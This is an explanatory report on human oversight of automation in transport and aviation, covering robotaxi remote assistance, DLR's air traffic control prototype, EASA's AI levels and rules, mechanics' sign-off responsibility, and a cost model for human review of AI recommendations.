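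Other companies give remote staff different powers. May Mobility's agents can approve driving choices that a vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, although the vehicle can still reject or delay them. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

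The Markey report found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Waymo argued that people can learn little about its cars from the number of requests for help, because the cars resolve most of them alone. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but Senator Markey also asked how many answers changed what a car did, and the objection doesn't apply to that number.

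Waymo's staffing figures don't show how often its cars need help. It had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February, and Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* later put the fleet at over 3,800. Even with one agent for every 43 cars, requests could be frequent. The February fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every three miles driven. The real number may be far lower, since agents have other duties and some must be free for the next request.

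An incident in Austin, Texas, illustrates the risk of a remote agent giving an automated car a wrong answer. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

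Markey's office concludes that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This doubt is reasonable. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but rejecting advice is much harder when the car requested help because its own evidence was unclear.

The report also raises the possibility that the agent lacked an American driving licence or had received outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines doesn't explain the mistake. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems an unlikely cause, since both vehicles had stopped. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. A designer could reduce the risk by having the car wait when its sensor data conflicts with the agent's answer, or by asking a second agent when a wrong answer could endanger children.

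A car also has to detect when it needs help. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a robotaxi that tried to drive past a police car weaving across a California freeway to hold back traffic. Most human drivers can guess that they should stay behind, even if they don't know what the manoeuvre is called. If a car misinterprets the situation with high confidence, it may not request help, and a remote agent who isn't watching can't correct it.

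### LOKI and the digital air traffic controller

Task sharing is less developed in safety-critical work. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied it in a four-year project called LOKI. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) describes two prototypes. The Intelligent Pilot Assistance System analyses information and helps pilots choose a new route or an alternative airport, but leaves the decision to them. The Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC) can carry out some air traffic control tasks by itself and coordinates with a human controller to divide the tasks between them.

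DIRC comes closer to collaboration because the division of work can change while aircraft are in the sector, the block of airspace a controller is responsible for. For example, a controller might take over a complicated conflict between two flights and leave DIRC to handle the routine ones. DLR wanted people to keep control of the AI, so the controller and DIRC don't have equal authority.

Controllers contributed to the design before DLR tested it. *LOKI* (Bruder, 2024) describes workshops with controllers and human factors experts in 2022, followed by an online survey of controllers in 2023. The team planned to design the system around their requirements, revise it as necessary, and run a validation study in autumn 2025. The project's partners included the German and Austrian air traffic control providers, the international federation of controllers' associations, and EASA, whose AI levels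 distinguish cooperation from collaboration.

DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports that in simulations, European controllers and DIRC together safely and efficiently managed up to 25% more traffic than the specified maximum for a sector. For a sector with a maximum of 40 flights an hour, that would mean handling up to 50.

The result is promising, but the comparison makes it hard to tell how much DIRC helped. The specified maximum is a planning limit, and controllers may be able to exceed it in a simulator without any AI. A better comparison would give the same controllers the same traffic with and without DIRC. The "up to" figure is also the best result, not the average. Neither of DLR's announcements gives the number of controllers or compares their errors with and without the system.

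A simulation is also a weak test of rare failures. Suppose controllers worked with DIRC for 300 simulated hours without a serious error. This would give 95% confidence only that such errors happen less than about once in 100 hours. At that rate, a sector open all year (8,760 hours) could still have nearly 90 serious errors. Simulators leave out unforeseen faults, as Bainbridge pointed out, and a few days of testing can't show whether controllers become complacent after a year without a failure.

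The extra traffic would make it harder for the controller to take over. If DIRC were handling 25 of the 50 flights when it failed, the controller would suddenly go from 25 flights to 50, ten more than the sector normally accepts. DLR intends DIRC to let one controller run a sector, so there may be no colleague nearby to help. Before using the full increase in capacity, DLR would need to show that a controller can cope with a sudden failure at that level of traffic, or that neighbouring sectors can take flights quickly enough.

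LOKI also studied trust, and DLR found that good performance isn't enough to create it. People also need clear information about what the AI can and can't do, suitable training, and a gradual introduction of new functions. With a gradual introduction, an air traffic control provider could also start DIRC at normal traffic levels and learn how often it fails before depending on it for more.

### Do people and AI do better together?

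DLR's figures don't show whether the human controllers and DIRC did better together than the better of them would have alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues made this comparison across more than a hundred studies. As Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing*, people and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations lost performance in decision tasks and gained in tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to do worse than the better partner when the AI was better than the person, and to gain when it wasn't.

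A worked example may make it easier to see how adding a competent person can reduce performance. Suppose a computer diagnoses 90 of 100 faults correctly and a mechanic alone diagnoses 80. The mechanic is right about 6 of the computer's 10 mistakes but wrong about 16 faults that the computer gets right. The result depends on whose answer the mechanic uses when they disagree:

| What the mechanic does | Correct diagnoses |
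|---|---|
| Ignores the computer | 80 |
| Keeps half of the 6 right answers and half of the 16 wrong ones | 85 |
| Always follows the computer | 90 |
| Keeps 5 of the 6 right answers and only 3 of the 16 wrong ones | 92 |
| Always chooses correctly | 96 |

The mechanic has useful knowledge but can't always tell when to use it, which is another reason to display the readings behind each diagnosis.

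The meta-analysis doesn't establish Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, because a better model also raises the standard for comparison. Suppose a mechanic correctly diagnoses 80 faults alone and 83 with help from an older computer, which diagnoses 70 by itself. A new computer diagnoses 90 by itself, and the mechanic reaches 85 with its help. The pair now does worse than the computer alone, but it diagnoses more faults than before. Performance could still fall if a better model made the mechanic much less careful, but researchers would have to measure that directly.

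The difference between creating and deciding is also plausible. A person writing a repair report can keep the good parts of an AI's draft and rewrite the rest, but someone deciding whether to replace a valve usually has to choose one answer over the other. Fault diagnosis is therefore a relatively difficult case for collaboration. In the circuit-board experiment by Hou, Lin and Drury, the computer searched for defects and the person judged them, so each did a different part of the task.

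The order of work may matter as well. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models how AI affects engineers who are looking for hazards in a design. When an engineer reviews an AI's list, four effects may reduce what the engineer finds:

- The list influences what the engineer thinks of as a hazard.
- Checking the list takes time away from looking for what it omits. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60 to 70% of the effort.
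- The engineer may doubt a hazard that the AI didn't mention.
- Managers may allow less time because the AI produced its draft so quickly.

Siddique multiplies these effects, since each one reduces what is left after the others. For illustration, suppose an engineer alone would find 70% of the hazards, the AI would find 50%, and each effect leaves the engineer with 80% of their remaining ability. The engineer's own share falls to 0.7 × 0.8⁴, or about 29%. If the two find hazards independently, their combined list contains:

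1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.29) ≈ 64%

This is less than the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer and the AI worked separately and combined their lists at the end, the only remaining effect would be the lost time. The engineer would find 56%, and the combined list would contain 78%. The engineer could also make a list first and then ask the AI what is missing, much like the "sparring partner" in Herrmann's patterns for predictive maintenance. That avoids the first two effects, though the engineer may still defer too readily to the AI when revising the list.

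This model describes what could happen, and the sizes of the effects are uncertain. It also counts only the real hazards that people and AI find. Combining separate lists may take a long time if the AI's list contains many invalid hazards. Siddique cites a test of four language models in which only 19 to 37% of the hazard scenarios were valid, and another study in which 64% of a model's answers contained useful information. These figures describe the AI's drafts, not the finished work of an engineer who used them.

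Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. This supports the general concern, but consulting differs from hazard analysis. A direct test would measure missed hazards and time spent for engineers alone, an AI alone, and engineers using the AI either before or after doing their own analysis.

### Should people call the AI a teammate?

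Supporters of the word "teammate" hope it will change what engineers design. Johnson and colleagues' *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* discusses machines that would function less like tools and more like teammates. Engineers who think of a diagnostic computer as a tool may concentrate on its accuracy, but the idea of a teammate gives them more reason to consider how it will warn the mechanic that it cannot proceed and what information the mechanic should give it.

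Critics object that a team normally shares responsibility, while an AI can't bear any. A mechanic who signs a release to service can lose a licence if the work was unsafe. Calling the computer a teammate doesn't change this, but it may suggest that the mechanic and the computer had comparable control. If the computer displayed only its conclusion and the airline expected a signature within five minutes, the mechanic would have much of the responsibility but little chance to exercise judgement.

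The word "teammate" may also encourage people to expect human abilities from a machine. Klein and colleagues used the term more carefully than many later users. They compared a possible machine teammate to a child or novice and expected it to interpret language too literally. Someone who knows about these limits will check the machine's work, but someone who hears only "teammate" may assume that it will report any problem it detects.

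Wilson and colleagues make a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". They use "humanwashing" to describe companies mentioning a person's involvement to make a system look safe when that person has no evident effect on its decisions. Regulation can give companies a reason to do this. Wilson and colleagues note that some rights under European data protection law apply only when a decision is based solely on automated processing, so adding a person may remove a protection without adding a useful check.

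The term "teammate" can be misused in the same way, but it can still help designers think about coordination. Shneiderman's separation of human control from automation suggests a reasonable compromise, in which designers make an AI communicate and share tasks well while stating plainly which decisions the person controls. The term becomes misleading when a company uses it instead of saying what the person controls.

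An airline can also test whether a mechanic's oversight is working. Suppose inspections show that 5% of a computer's repair proposals are wrong, and a mechanic has approved 200 in a row. A mechanic who caught every wrong proposal would have less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of approving that many in a row. Even one who caught only half of them would have a chance below 1%. The approvals would be strong evidence that the check wasn't working, but the airline would still need to find out whether the mechanic was careless or had too little time and information. It would have to do so before it blamed the mechanic or added a second person to approve the same screen.

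## Who may decide and who is responsible under the rules

An airline has to establish what the rules required of a mechanic before blaming them for approving a bad repair. In Europe, long-standing maintenance rules determine who signs for the work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adding AI rules that depend on how much a system may decide by itself, but most are still drafts.

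### EASA's AI levels

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, 2024) classifies systems by the function the AI performs and how much authority the "end user" keeps. The end user is the pilot, controller, mechanic or other person who works with the system. The functions come from the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described.

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides | Who can override the AI |
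|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Person | Person, by disregarding the information |
| 1B: assistance | Supports a choice between options | Person | Person, by choosing differently |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts within a division of tasks fixed in advance | Person, or AI under the person's direction | Person, for every decision and action |
| 2B: collaboration | Decides and acts on its share, which can change during the work | Person or AI | Person, for every action |
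| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts | AI | Person, for selected decisions, after an alert |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts | AI | Nobody |

A fourth main level, Level 0, has since appeared below these. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes it as AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or being linked to a decision. Software that sorts old safety reports for an archive might qualify.

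At Level 2A, an automatic landing system might decide to continue the approach, but the pilot can abandon the landing. At Level 2B, the AI might manage the aircraft's speed while the pilot manages its attitude and trim. The pilot normally leaves the throttles alone but can intervene. EASA describes the pilot's authority as full at 2A and partial at 2B, because at 2B the AI makes some decisions without approval.

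The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for responsibility. At Levels 1 and 2, the user can always intervene, and EASA considers the user still accountable for the operation. At Level 3A, for example, someone supervising a fleet of drones might end one drone's flight after an alarm but have no part in any other decision about that drone. EASA accepts that giving a machine this much authority will require rethinking who is accountable.

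Unlike the older scales, EASA's scale gives a system one fixed level, based on the most it can do. A virtual co-pilot that can collaborate is at Level 2B even while it is only displaying the weather. This is a cautious choice, because EASA uses the level to decide how much evidence a developer must provide. But it also means the level doesn't describe the pilot's job at any particular moment.

The level doesn't measure danger either. EASA considers danger separately, through assurance levels that run down from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. In 2024 it said it would initially accept machine learning trained on labelled examples only at level C or below. The limit is sensible, but it depends on a correct safety assessment. Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down on Lion Air 610, as "major". That would normally correspond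 to level C, so the limit wouldn't have excluded a machine-learning version.

Much existing automation falls outside the AI levels because Issue 02 classifies only systems that contain machine learning. A conventional diagnostic program and a trained model could give a mechanic the same instruction to replace a valve, but EASA would expect a different kind of evidence for each.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August 2026. Issue 02 gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2 but only outlines Level 3. The proposed issue explores Level 3, including operations in which the user is remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

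### Two maintenance examples

Issue 02 applies the levels to two proposed maintenance systems. One predicts corrosion so that planners can decide when to inspect, and the other looks for damage in images taken during an inspection.

Airlines now inspect for corrosion at fixed intervals, which they adjust based on earlier findings. The proposed system would estimate the corrosion risk for each area of each aircraft from records of where the aircraft had been, the temperature, rainfall and pollution in those places, the de-icing fluids it had received, and whether it had carried seafood. Planners could then inspect high-risk areas sooner and others later.

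EASA classifies this system as Level 1A if it only provides information. If it helps an engineer decide when to inspect, it could be Level 1B. A weekly report of the corrosion risk would be closer to 1A, and a warning when the risk crosses a threshold would be closer to 1B. EASA thinks a version that scheduled inspections automatically could reach Level 3A, although people could still reject the system's inspection requests or carry out inspections it hadn't requested.

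The system's level of automation matters less for safety than whether it brings an inspection forward or postpones it. An unnecessary early inspection costs money, and mechanics may damage something when they open up the structure. If a wrong estimate leads a planner to postpone an inspection, corrosion can grow undetected. The same Level 1A system could produce both estimates, but the airline needs much better evidence to postpone an inspection than to bring one forward.

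The image system is for thermography, in which an inspector heats a part and photographs it with an infrared camera. Damage or trapped water changes how the part holds and conducts heat. The AI would highlight suspicious areas, classify the damage and estimate its severity. It could also show earlier repairs and the largest damage allowed in each area, which inspectors now have to look up.

The inspector would then decide whether the part was sound, had only allowable damage, or needed a closer inspection or repair, and would sign off the inspection. Because the inspector keeps the final decision, the system is Level 1B. EASA considers higher levels technically possible, but they would require changes to the regulations and to the current philosophy of maintenance.

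EASA expects the AI to make inspections more consistent, since people's attention varies and much of the work happens at night. It also warns that inspectors may look less thoroughly where the AI has found nothing. As EASA points out, organisations already have safety management systems for human errors of this kind, but these systems can't correct a missed crack unless somebody discovers it.

The model in the image system could pass EASA's proposed check by memorising its training examples, yet still miss real damage that looks slightly different. The check follows the way inspectors calibrate ordinary equipment, using test pieces with artificial defects, which the aircraft manufacturer specifies. The user would train the model on a set of examples from the manufacturer, then demonstrate that it classifies all of those examples correctly.

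Issue 02 elsewhere defines a test set as independent of the training data, and an inspection model needs such a set too. Even an independent test set proves little if it is small. A model that misses 6% of damage would have about a 1 in 22 chance of identifying all 50 damaged samples in a test set of 50 independent ones.

### Which rules are binding

A developer can use the concept paper to anticipate what EASA will require, and EASA can refer to it in a particular approval project. But EASA states that the paper isn't definitive guidance.

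EASA took the first step towards dedicated rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but had not published it when Ryan wrote.

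NPA 2025-07 responds to the European Union's AI Act, a general law that imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the full high-risk rules apply directly to products such as toys and medical devices, but for civil aviation the Act relies mainly on aviation law to incorporate its requirements.

Article 108 makes this connection by amending the EU's main aviation safety law, Regulation 2018/1139. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules about AI used as a safety component. A further law, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this by adding a similar paragraph to seven articles of the aviation law, while leaving aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

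These provisions direct the people who write aviation rules. They don't require mechanics to do anything new, and the phrase "taken into account" allows rule-writers to adapt the requirements. It is also unclear how far the provisions cover maintenance tools. An AI that helps fly the aircraft could easily be a safety component, but it is less clear whether an infrared camera with image analysis, which is used only on the ground, would be one. EASA wants its framework to be usable beyond the parts of aviation listed in Article 108.

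Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it, so Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision.

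A mechanic would have difficulty interpreting the output of a diagnostic computer that displayed "replace valve" without any readings. Article 14 also covers helping people stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is weak protection. In the Berlin experiment, most students followed a wrong diagnosis even after being warned that the computer could fail.

The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), postponed many of the Act's duties. Duties for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and employment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The aviation rules that would contain the detailed duties are unfinished and will need their own dates, so neither of these dates is a simple deadline for a maintenance company.

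In September 2026 the main documents had the following status:

| Document | Status | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance | Indicates what EASA may ask for |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft | Explores Level 3 and more kinds of AI |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting EASA's responses to comments | None yet |
| Second proposal | Planned | None yet |
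| AI Act and Regulation 2026/1744 | Law | Reach aviation mainly through future aviation rules |
| Existing maintenance regulations | Law | Determine who signs and what they certify |

### What the mechanic's signature covers

Before an airliner flies again after maintenance, staff sign a statement called the release to service. Part-145 of European Regulation 1321/2014, which governs maintenance organisations, sets the requirements for this release. The organisation authorises its certifying staff, who normally need a licence covering the aircraft type and the kind of work. A mechanic with a basic licence can release simple tasks that they did themselves, while mechanical and avionics specialists can release more complex work. After major maintenance in a hangar, one person may release the whole aircraft once specialists have confirmed their parts of the work.

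The signatory certifies that the organisation has properly carried out the work ordered, following its procedures and the approved instructions, and that no known failure to meet requirements would endanger the flight. The signature does not guarantee that the aircraft has no faults, so a mechanic who fits a valve correctly can truthfully sign for the job even if a hidden crack elsewhere causes an accident the next day.

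The release also doesn't certify that the airline ordered the right work. EASA notes that a separate organisation manages the aircraft's continuing airworthiness and determines what maintenance the aircraft needs and when. If that organisation postpones an inspection because of the corrosion model, the mechanic who signs for the other jobs hasn't certified that the postponement was safe. The organisation that planned the work is primarily responsible for relying on the model.

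The image system is different because its output is evidence about the work being certified. Suppose an inspector has to examine 40 panels and the AI highlights three. If the inspector studies those three and glances at the rest, the record may still state that they inspected all 40. The signature has the same legal meaning as before, but for the other 37 panels it now relies mostly on the AI. If the AI misses a crack, the damage isn't "known" to anyone, so the signatory may be acting honestly.

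People who sign for maintenance work have always relied on other people and on instruments, because whoever releases an airliner after a month of maintenance can't have watched every job. The specialists who did the work have licences, can explain what they did, and can refuse to sign. None of this is true of an AI in the same sense, so the organisation needs other grounds for relying on it, such as tests of the AI on the relevant type of damage and a record of the model's version, its output and what the inspector checked.

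### When an AI tool needs qualification

An organisation can justify relying on a tool by qualifying it, which means showing that it is dependable enough for a particular use. EASA's position in September 2026 was that a tool may not need qualification if people verify its output fully and independently. If people use the output in safety-related work without that check, the organisation should have the tool qualified to a standard that matches the risk. EASA described this in a conference paper as what the framework should do, so it isn't yet a binding rule.

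For the stuck valve, the mechanic might take a separate pressure reading and follow the ordinary procedure to confirm the computer's diagnosis. The mechanic would then have used the diagnosis to decide where to look, but would base the release on their own evidence. If the mechanic instead replaced the valve on the computer's recommendation and accepted the same computer's test afterwards, nobody would have independently checked the computer's output.

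Verifying that a tool has missed nothing is much harder than checking what it has flagged. Suppose an AI examines images of 1,000 panels, 20 of which are damaged, and highlights 60 panels, including 19 of the damaged ones. An inspector can check those 60 and discard the 41 false alarms. But the last damaged panel is among the 940 that the AI didn't highlight, so a full check would mean inspecting all of them, which would take up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

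An airline that wants to save inspection time will therefore usually have to rely on the AI where it finds nothing, and under EASA's position it would need to qualify the tool for that. It can avoid qualification by having the inspector examine every panel as before, with the AI as a second check. This saves no time but could improve safety, provided the inspector examines each panel before seeing the AI's highlights. Otherwise, the highlights influence where the inspector looks, and the inspector's check is no longer independent.

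EASA's test is sound because it depends on how people use a tool, whatever its maker calls it. The test's weakness is that an employer can record a full check while allowing only enough time for a partial one. EASA warns in the same paper that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. An auditor could compare the time allowed with the time a proper inspection takes, or add images of known damage to see whether inspectors catch what the AI misses.

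### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its approach in *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which, like the concept paper, is not a binding rule. The FAA planned to work within its existing safety system, introduce AI gradually, start with lower-risk uses, and rely on technical standards developed with industry. Unlike EASA, it didn't organise its plan around levels of human and AI authority.

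The FAA separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes once it is in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. EASA's Issue 02 makes a similar distinction by covering only models that developers freeze before approval. The agencies differ more in their language. The FAA warns against personifying AI and wants people to treat it as a tool they are responsible for, whereas EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming". But EASA also states that an AI has only a representation of a situation and isn't aware of it, so the practical difference may be small.

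The FAA and EASA are also cooperating. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA among the members of the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, alongside companies including Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

American maintenance rules also require a named person to approve an aircraft's return to service. A mechanic's signature in the maintenance record approves only the work performed. A mechanic who replaces a valve on an AI's advice would therefore face much the same problem under either set of rules, because the signature covers the replacement and the rules leave the mechanic and the employer to decide how far to trust the diagnosis.

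### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

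Designers, managers, computers and operators share control of an automated system, but after an accident people still look for one person whose action caused it. The operator is the easiest to find, because they were present and acted, or failed to act, just before the accident. The decisions that limited what the operator could see or do may date from years earlier. Elish's main examples of this are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France 447.

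A later case gives her argument some support. In 2018 a test car fitted with Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. American accident investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. The case fits Elish's pattern only partly, because a driver who was watching the road might have braked in time.

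Supporters of a named signatory reasonably reply that if a manufacturer, a software supplier, an airline and a mechanic share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked. A signatory knows that the final check is theirs and has the authority to ground the aircraft. Investigators also know whom to question first. Removing the signature because an AI provided some of the evidence would make it easier for everyone to avoid responsibility.

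But the person who signed for the work may not have been able to find the fault. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that, with air taxis, someone can be formally responsible yet lack the time, the knowledge or any practical way to change what happens. Yi wants accountability to follow the chain of decisions, from the designer who set a system's objectives to the person expected to intervene. This is a proposal in an opinion article, but it is compatible with having a named signatory.

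The Lion Air accident shows why both are necessary. The mechanic in Denpasar who installed the misaligned sensor had an approved test that could have revealed the error, but didn't record the readings. It is fair to hold that mechanic responsible for the missing record, even though a repair company had probably miscalibrated the sensor and Boeing had let one sensor move the stabiliser. The mechanic in Jakarta also released the aircraft, but had an incomplete report from the crew, and even the manual's full procedure wouldn't have detected the wrong angle.

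The two mechanics who signed had very different chances of finding the fault, so Elish's argument applies much better to the one in Jakarta than to the one in Denpasar. European law on reporting aviation incidents already recognises part of this difference, because it limits how far employers may punish staff for honest mistakes but does not protect gross negligence. In a case involving an AI tool, investigators would need to establish what the person signing could see, how long the employer allowed for the check, and whether anyone had ever refused to sign without being penalised for the delay.

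## Choosing a level of automation for a task

A designer can choose a level of automation for each part of a task by working out how that part could fail and whether a person could correct the failure in time. Parasuraman and colleagues intended their four-stage model to support such choices and proposed criteria for judging the result. The primary criteria are the users' mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include the automation's reliability, the risks of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the system works with other systems.

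In a safety-critical system, the "secondary" criteria are no less important than the primary ones. A design that keeps its operators alert and skilled is still unacceptable if it often fails and a failure could kill someone.

The criteria give the designer things to check but not a way of working. A practical procedure has five steps:

1. Split the task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.
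2. List the ways each stage could fail, including mistakes by the person.
3. Estimate whether a person could notice each failure and correct it before it does harm.
4. Set a level for each stage, then check the design against the criteria.
5. Test the design with failures included, and change the levels if people can't cope.

Designers can always leave a stage manual. According to the *Automation* chapter of the FAA's human factors design standard, designers should automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness. This rule is more useful as a requirement to justify each increase in automation than as a literal test. Taken literally, it would exclude nearly all automation, since a machine that takes over some of the work reduces a person's involvement in it.

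### Listing failures and the time to correct them

Designers may overlook failures that are less obvious than a wrong answer. Larwood and colleagues suggest questions to ask wherever a person and an AI exchange information. How often is the output acceptable, and do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? Does the same input always produce the same output? Does a tiny change in the input cause a large change in the output? Does the system report a confidence level? Does its performance decline gradually near the limits of its intended use?

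Analysts also compare how the designer expects people to use the output with how people might actually use it. For instance, a mechanic could treat a rough estimate of a valve's remaining life as permission to postpone an inspection. For each failure, the analysts trace the causes back and the effects forward through the task. This can reveal whether a later step would catch the mistake or make it worse.

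The time available is the time between the first sign of a failure and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm. In that time a person has to notice the sign, understand it and act. For the stuck hot-air valve, the analysis might look like this:

| Stage | Possible failure | Could the mechanic correct it in time? | Level to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A sensor gives a believable but wrong reading | Yes, by using a separate gauge before the repair | Computer collects the readings and displays them all |
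| Analysing it | The computer blames the valve for a leaking duct | Probably, if it displays its evidence | Computer ranks the possible causes |
| Choosing an action | It recommends an unnecessary replacement | Yes, before fitting the part | Computer recommends, mechanic decides |
| Choosing an action | It postpones a repair that can't wait | Perhaps not, because the aircraft may fly first | Computer can't postpone a repair by itself |
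| Carrying it out: ordering | It orders the wrong valve | Yes, by cancelling or returning it | Computer orders and reports |
| Carrying it out: fitting | The mechanic damages a seal | Yes, if the final test reveals it | Mechanic fits the valve |

The computer gets more authority to order a valve than to postpone a repair because the mechanic can usually reverse an order, even though ordering comes at a later stage.

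*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an airliner's collision-avoidance system that gives pilots instructions, such as to climb. Pilots are expected to begin the maneuver within five seconds. The system only advises, and pilots may disregard an instruction they are sure is wrong. But five seconds is too short to investigate a doubtful one, so a designer shouldn't count on pilots to catch subtle errors.

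Sometimes a small amount of automation can help at the last stage. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots responded immediately to a ground-proximity warning but left the speed brakes extended. Drag from these wing panels worked against the climb. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes when the pilots applied maximum thrust could have prevented the crash. Retracting the brakes is a good candidate for automation because the pilots had almost no time, and it is hard to imagine them wanting maximum thrust and extended speed brakes at once. The designer would still have to check what would happen if the mechanism retracted the brakes at the wrong moment.

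### Testing with failures included

A test in which everything works measures only the benefits of automation. The designer also needs to test what happens when the computer gives wrong advice, fails to give advice when it should, or stops halfway through a task. Equipment faults need a separate test, as the dispute over the nuclear control room studies showed.

The failures should come after a long period of correct operation, since people who expect a failure every few minutes will check more than they would at work. The test should also compare at least two levels of automation. If mechanics catch 60% of wrong diagnoses with one design, the designer can't tell whether that is good without knowing how well they do when the computer displays more evidence or leaves the diagnosis to them.

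### When approval is worth the cost

For many tasks, the hardest choice is whether a computer should wait for approval or act by itself. A simple calculation can help. The values below are illustrative and don't come from any airline:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the computer's advice is wrong | 0.02 |
| d | Chance that the reviewer catches an error | 0.5 or 0.1 |
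| r | Chance that the reviewer rejects good advice | 0.05 |
| E | Cost of an error that takes effect | $100,000 |
| R | Cost of rejecting good advice | $500 |
| V | Cost of one review | $200 |

If the computer acts automatically, errors cost p × E on average for each recommendation. If a person reviews the advice, and an error costs nothing more once the reviewer has caught it, the average cost is:

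p × (1 − d) × E + (1 − p) × r × R + V

Review is therefore cheaper when the errors it prevents cost more than the good advice it rejects and the reviewer's time:

p × d × E > (1 − p) × r × R + V

If the reviewer catches half the errors, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $1,000 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.05 × $500 + $200 = $224.50, so review pays. If the reviewer catches only a tenth, the left side falls to $200 and review no longer pays.

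Of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong. Review costs $224,500 with either reviewer. The better reviewer stops ten of the errors and saves $1 million, while the other stops two and saves $200,000. With these figures, review breaks even when the reviewer catches about 11% of errors.

Improving a poor reviewer's performance could save far more than removing the review, although removal would be easier. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.5 saves another $800 per recommendation. An airline might raise d by displaying the readings behind the diagnosis or by allowing more time for the review, although more time would also increase V.

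When someone only approves, d is likely to be low. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning an active controller into a passive monitor can be a poor design choice, especially when others still hold that person responsible for the outcome. In the Berlin experiment, about a quarter of the students rejected the wrong diagnosis, which would make d about 0.25. Review would still be worthwhile at that rate, but it would miss about three out of four errors.

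The airline can measure d by inserting wrong recommendations into the reviewer's work and stopping any that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer catches 10 of 20, the true rate is probably between 27% and 73%, well above the break-even point. If the reviewer catches 2 of 20, the true rate could be from about 1% to 32%, so the airline would need a longer test.

A more reliable computer weakens the case for review. If only 0.5% of its advice is wrong, a reviewer who catches half the errors saves $250 per recommendation and costs about $225. Complacency could then lower d enough that review costs more than it saves. Even without review, the airline is better off with the new computer, whose errors cost an average of $500 per recommendation, compared with $1,224.50 for the old computer with the better reviewer.

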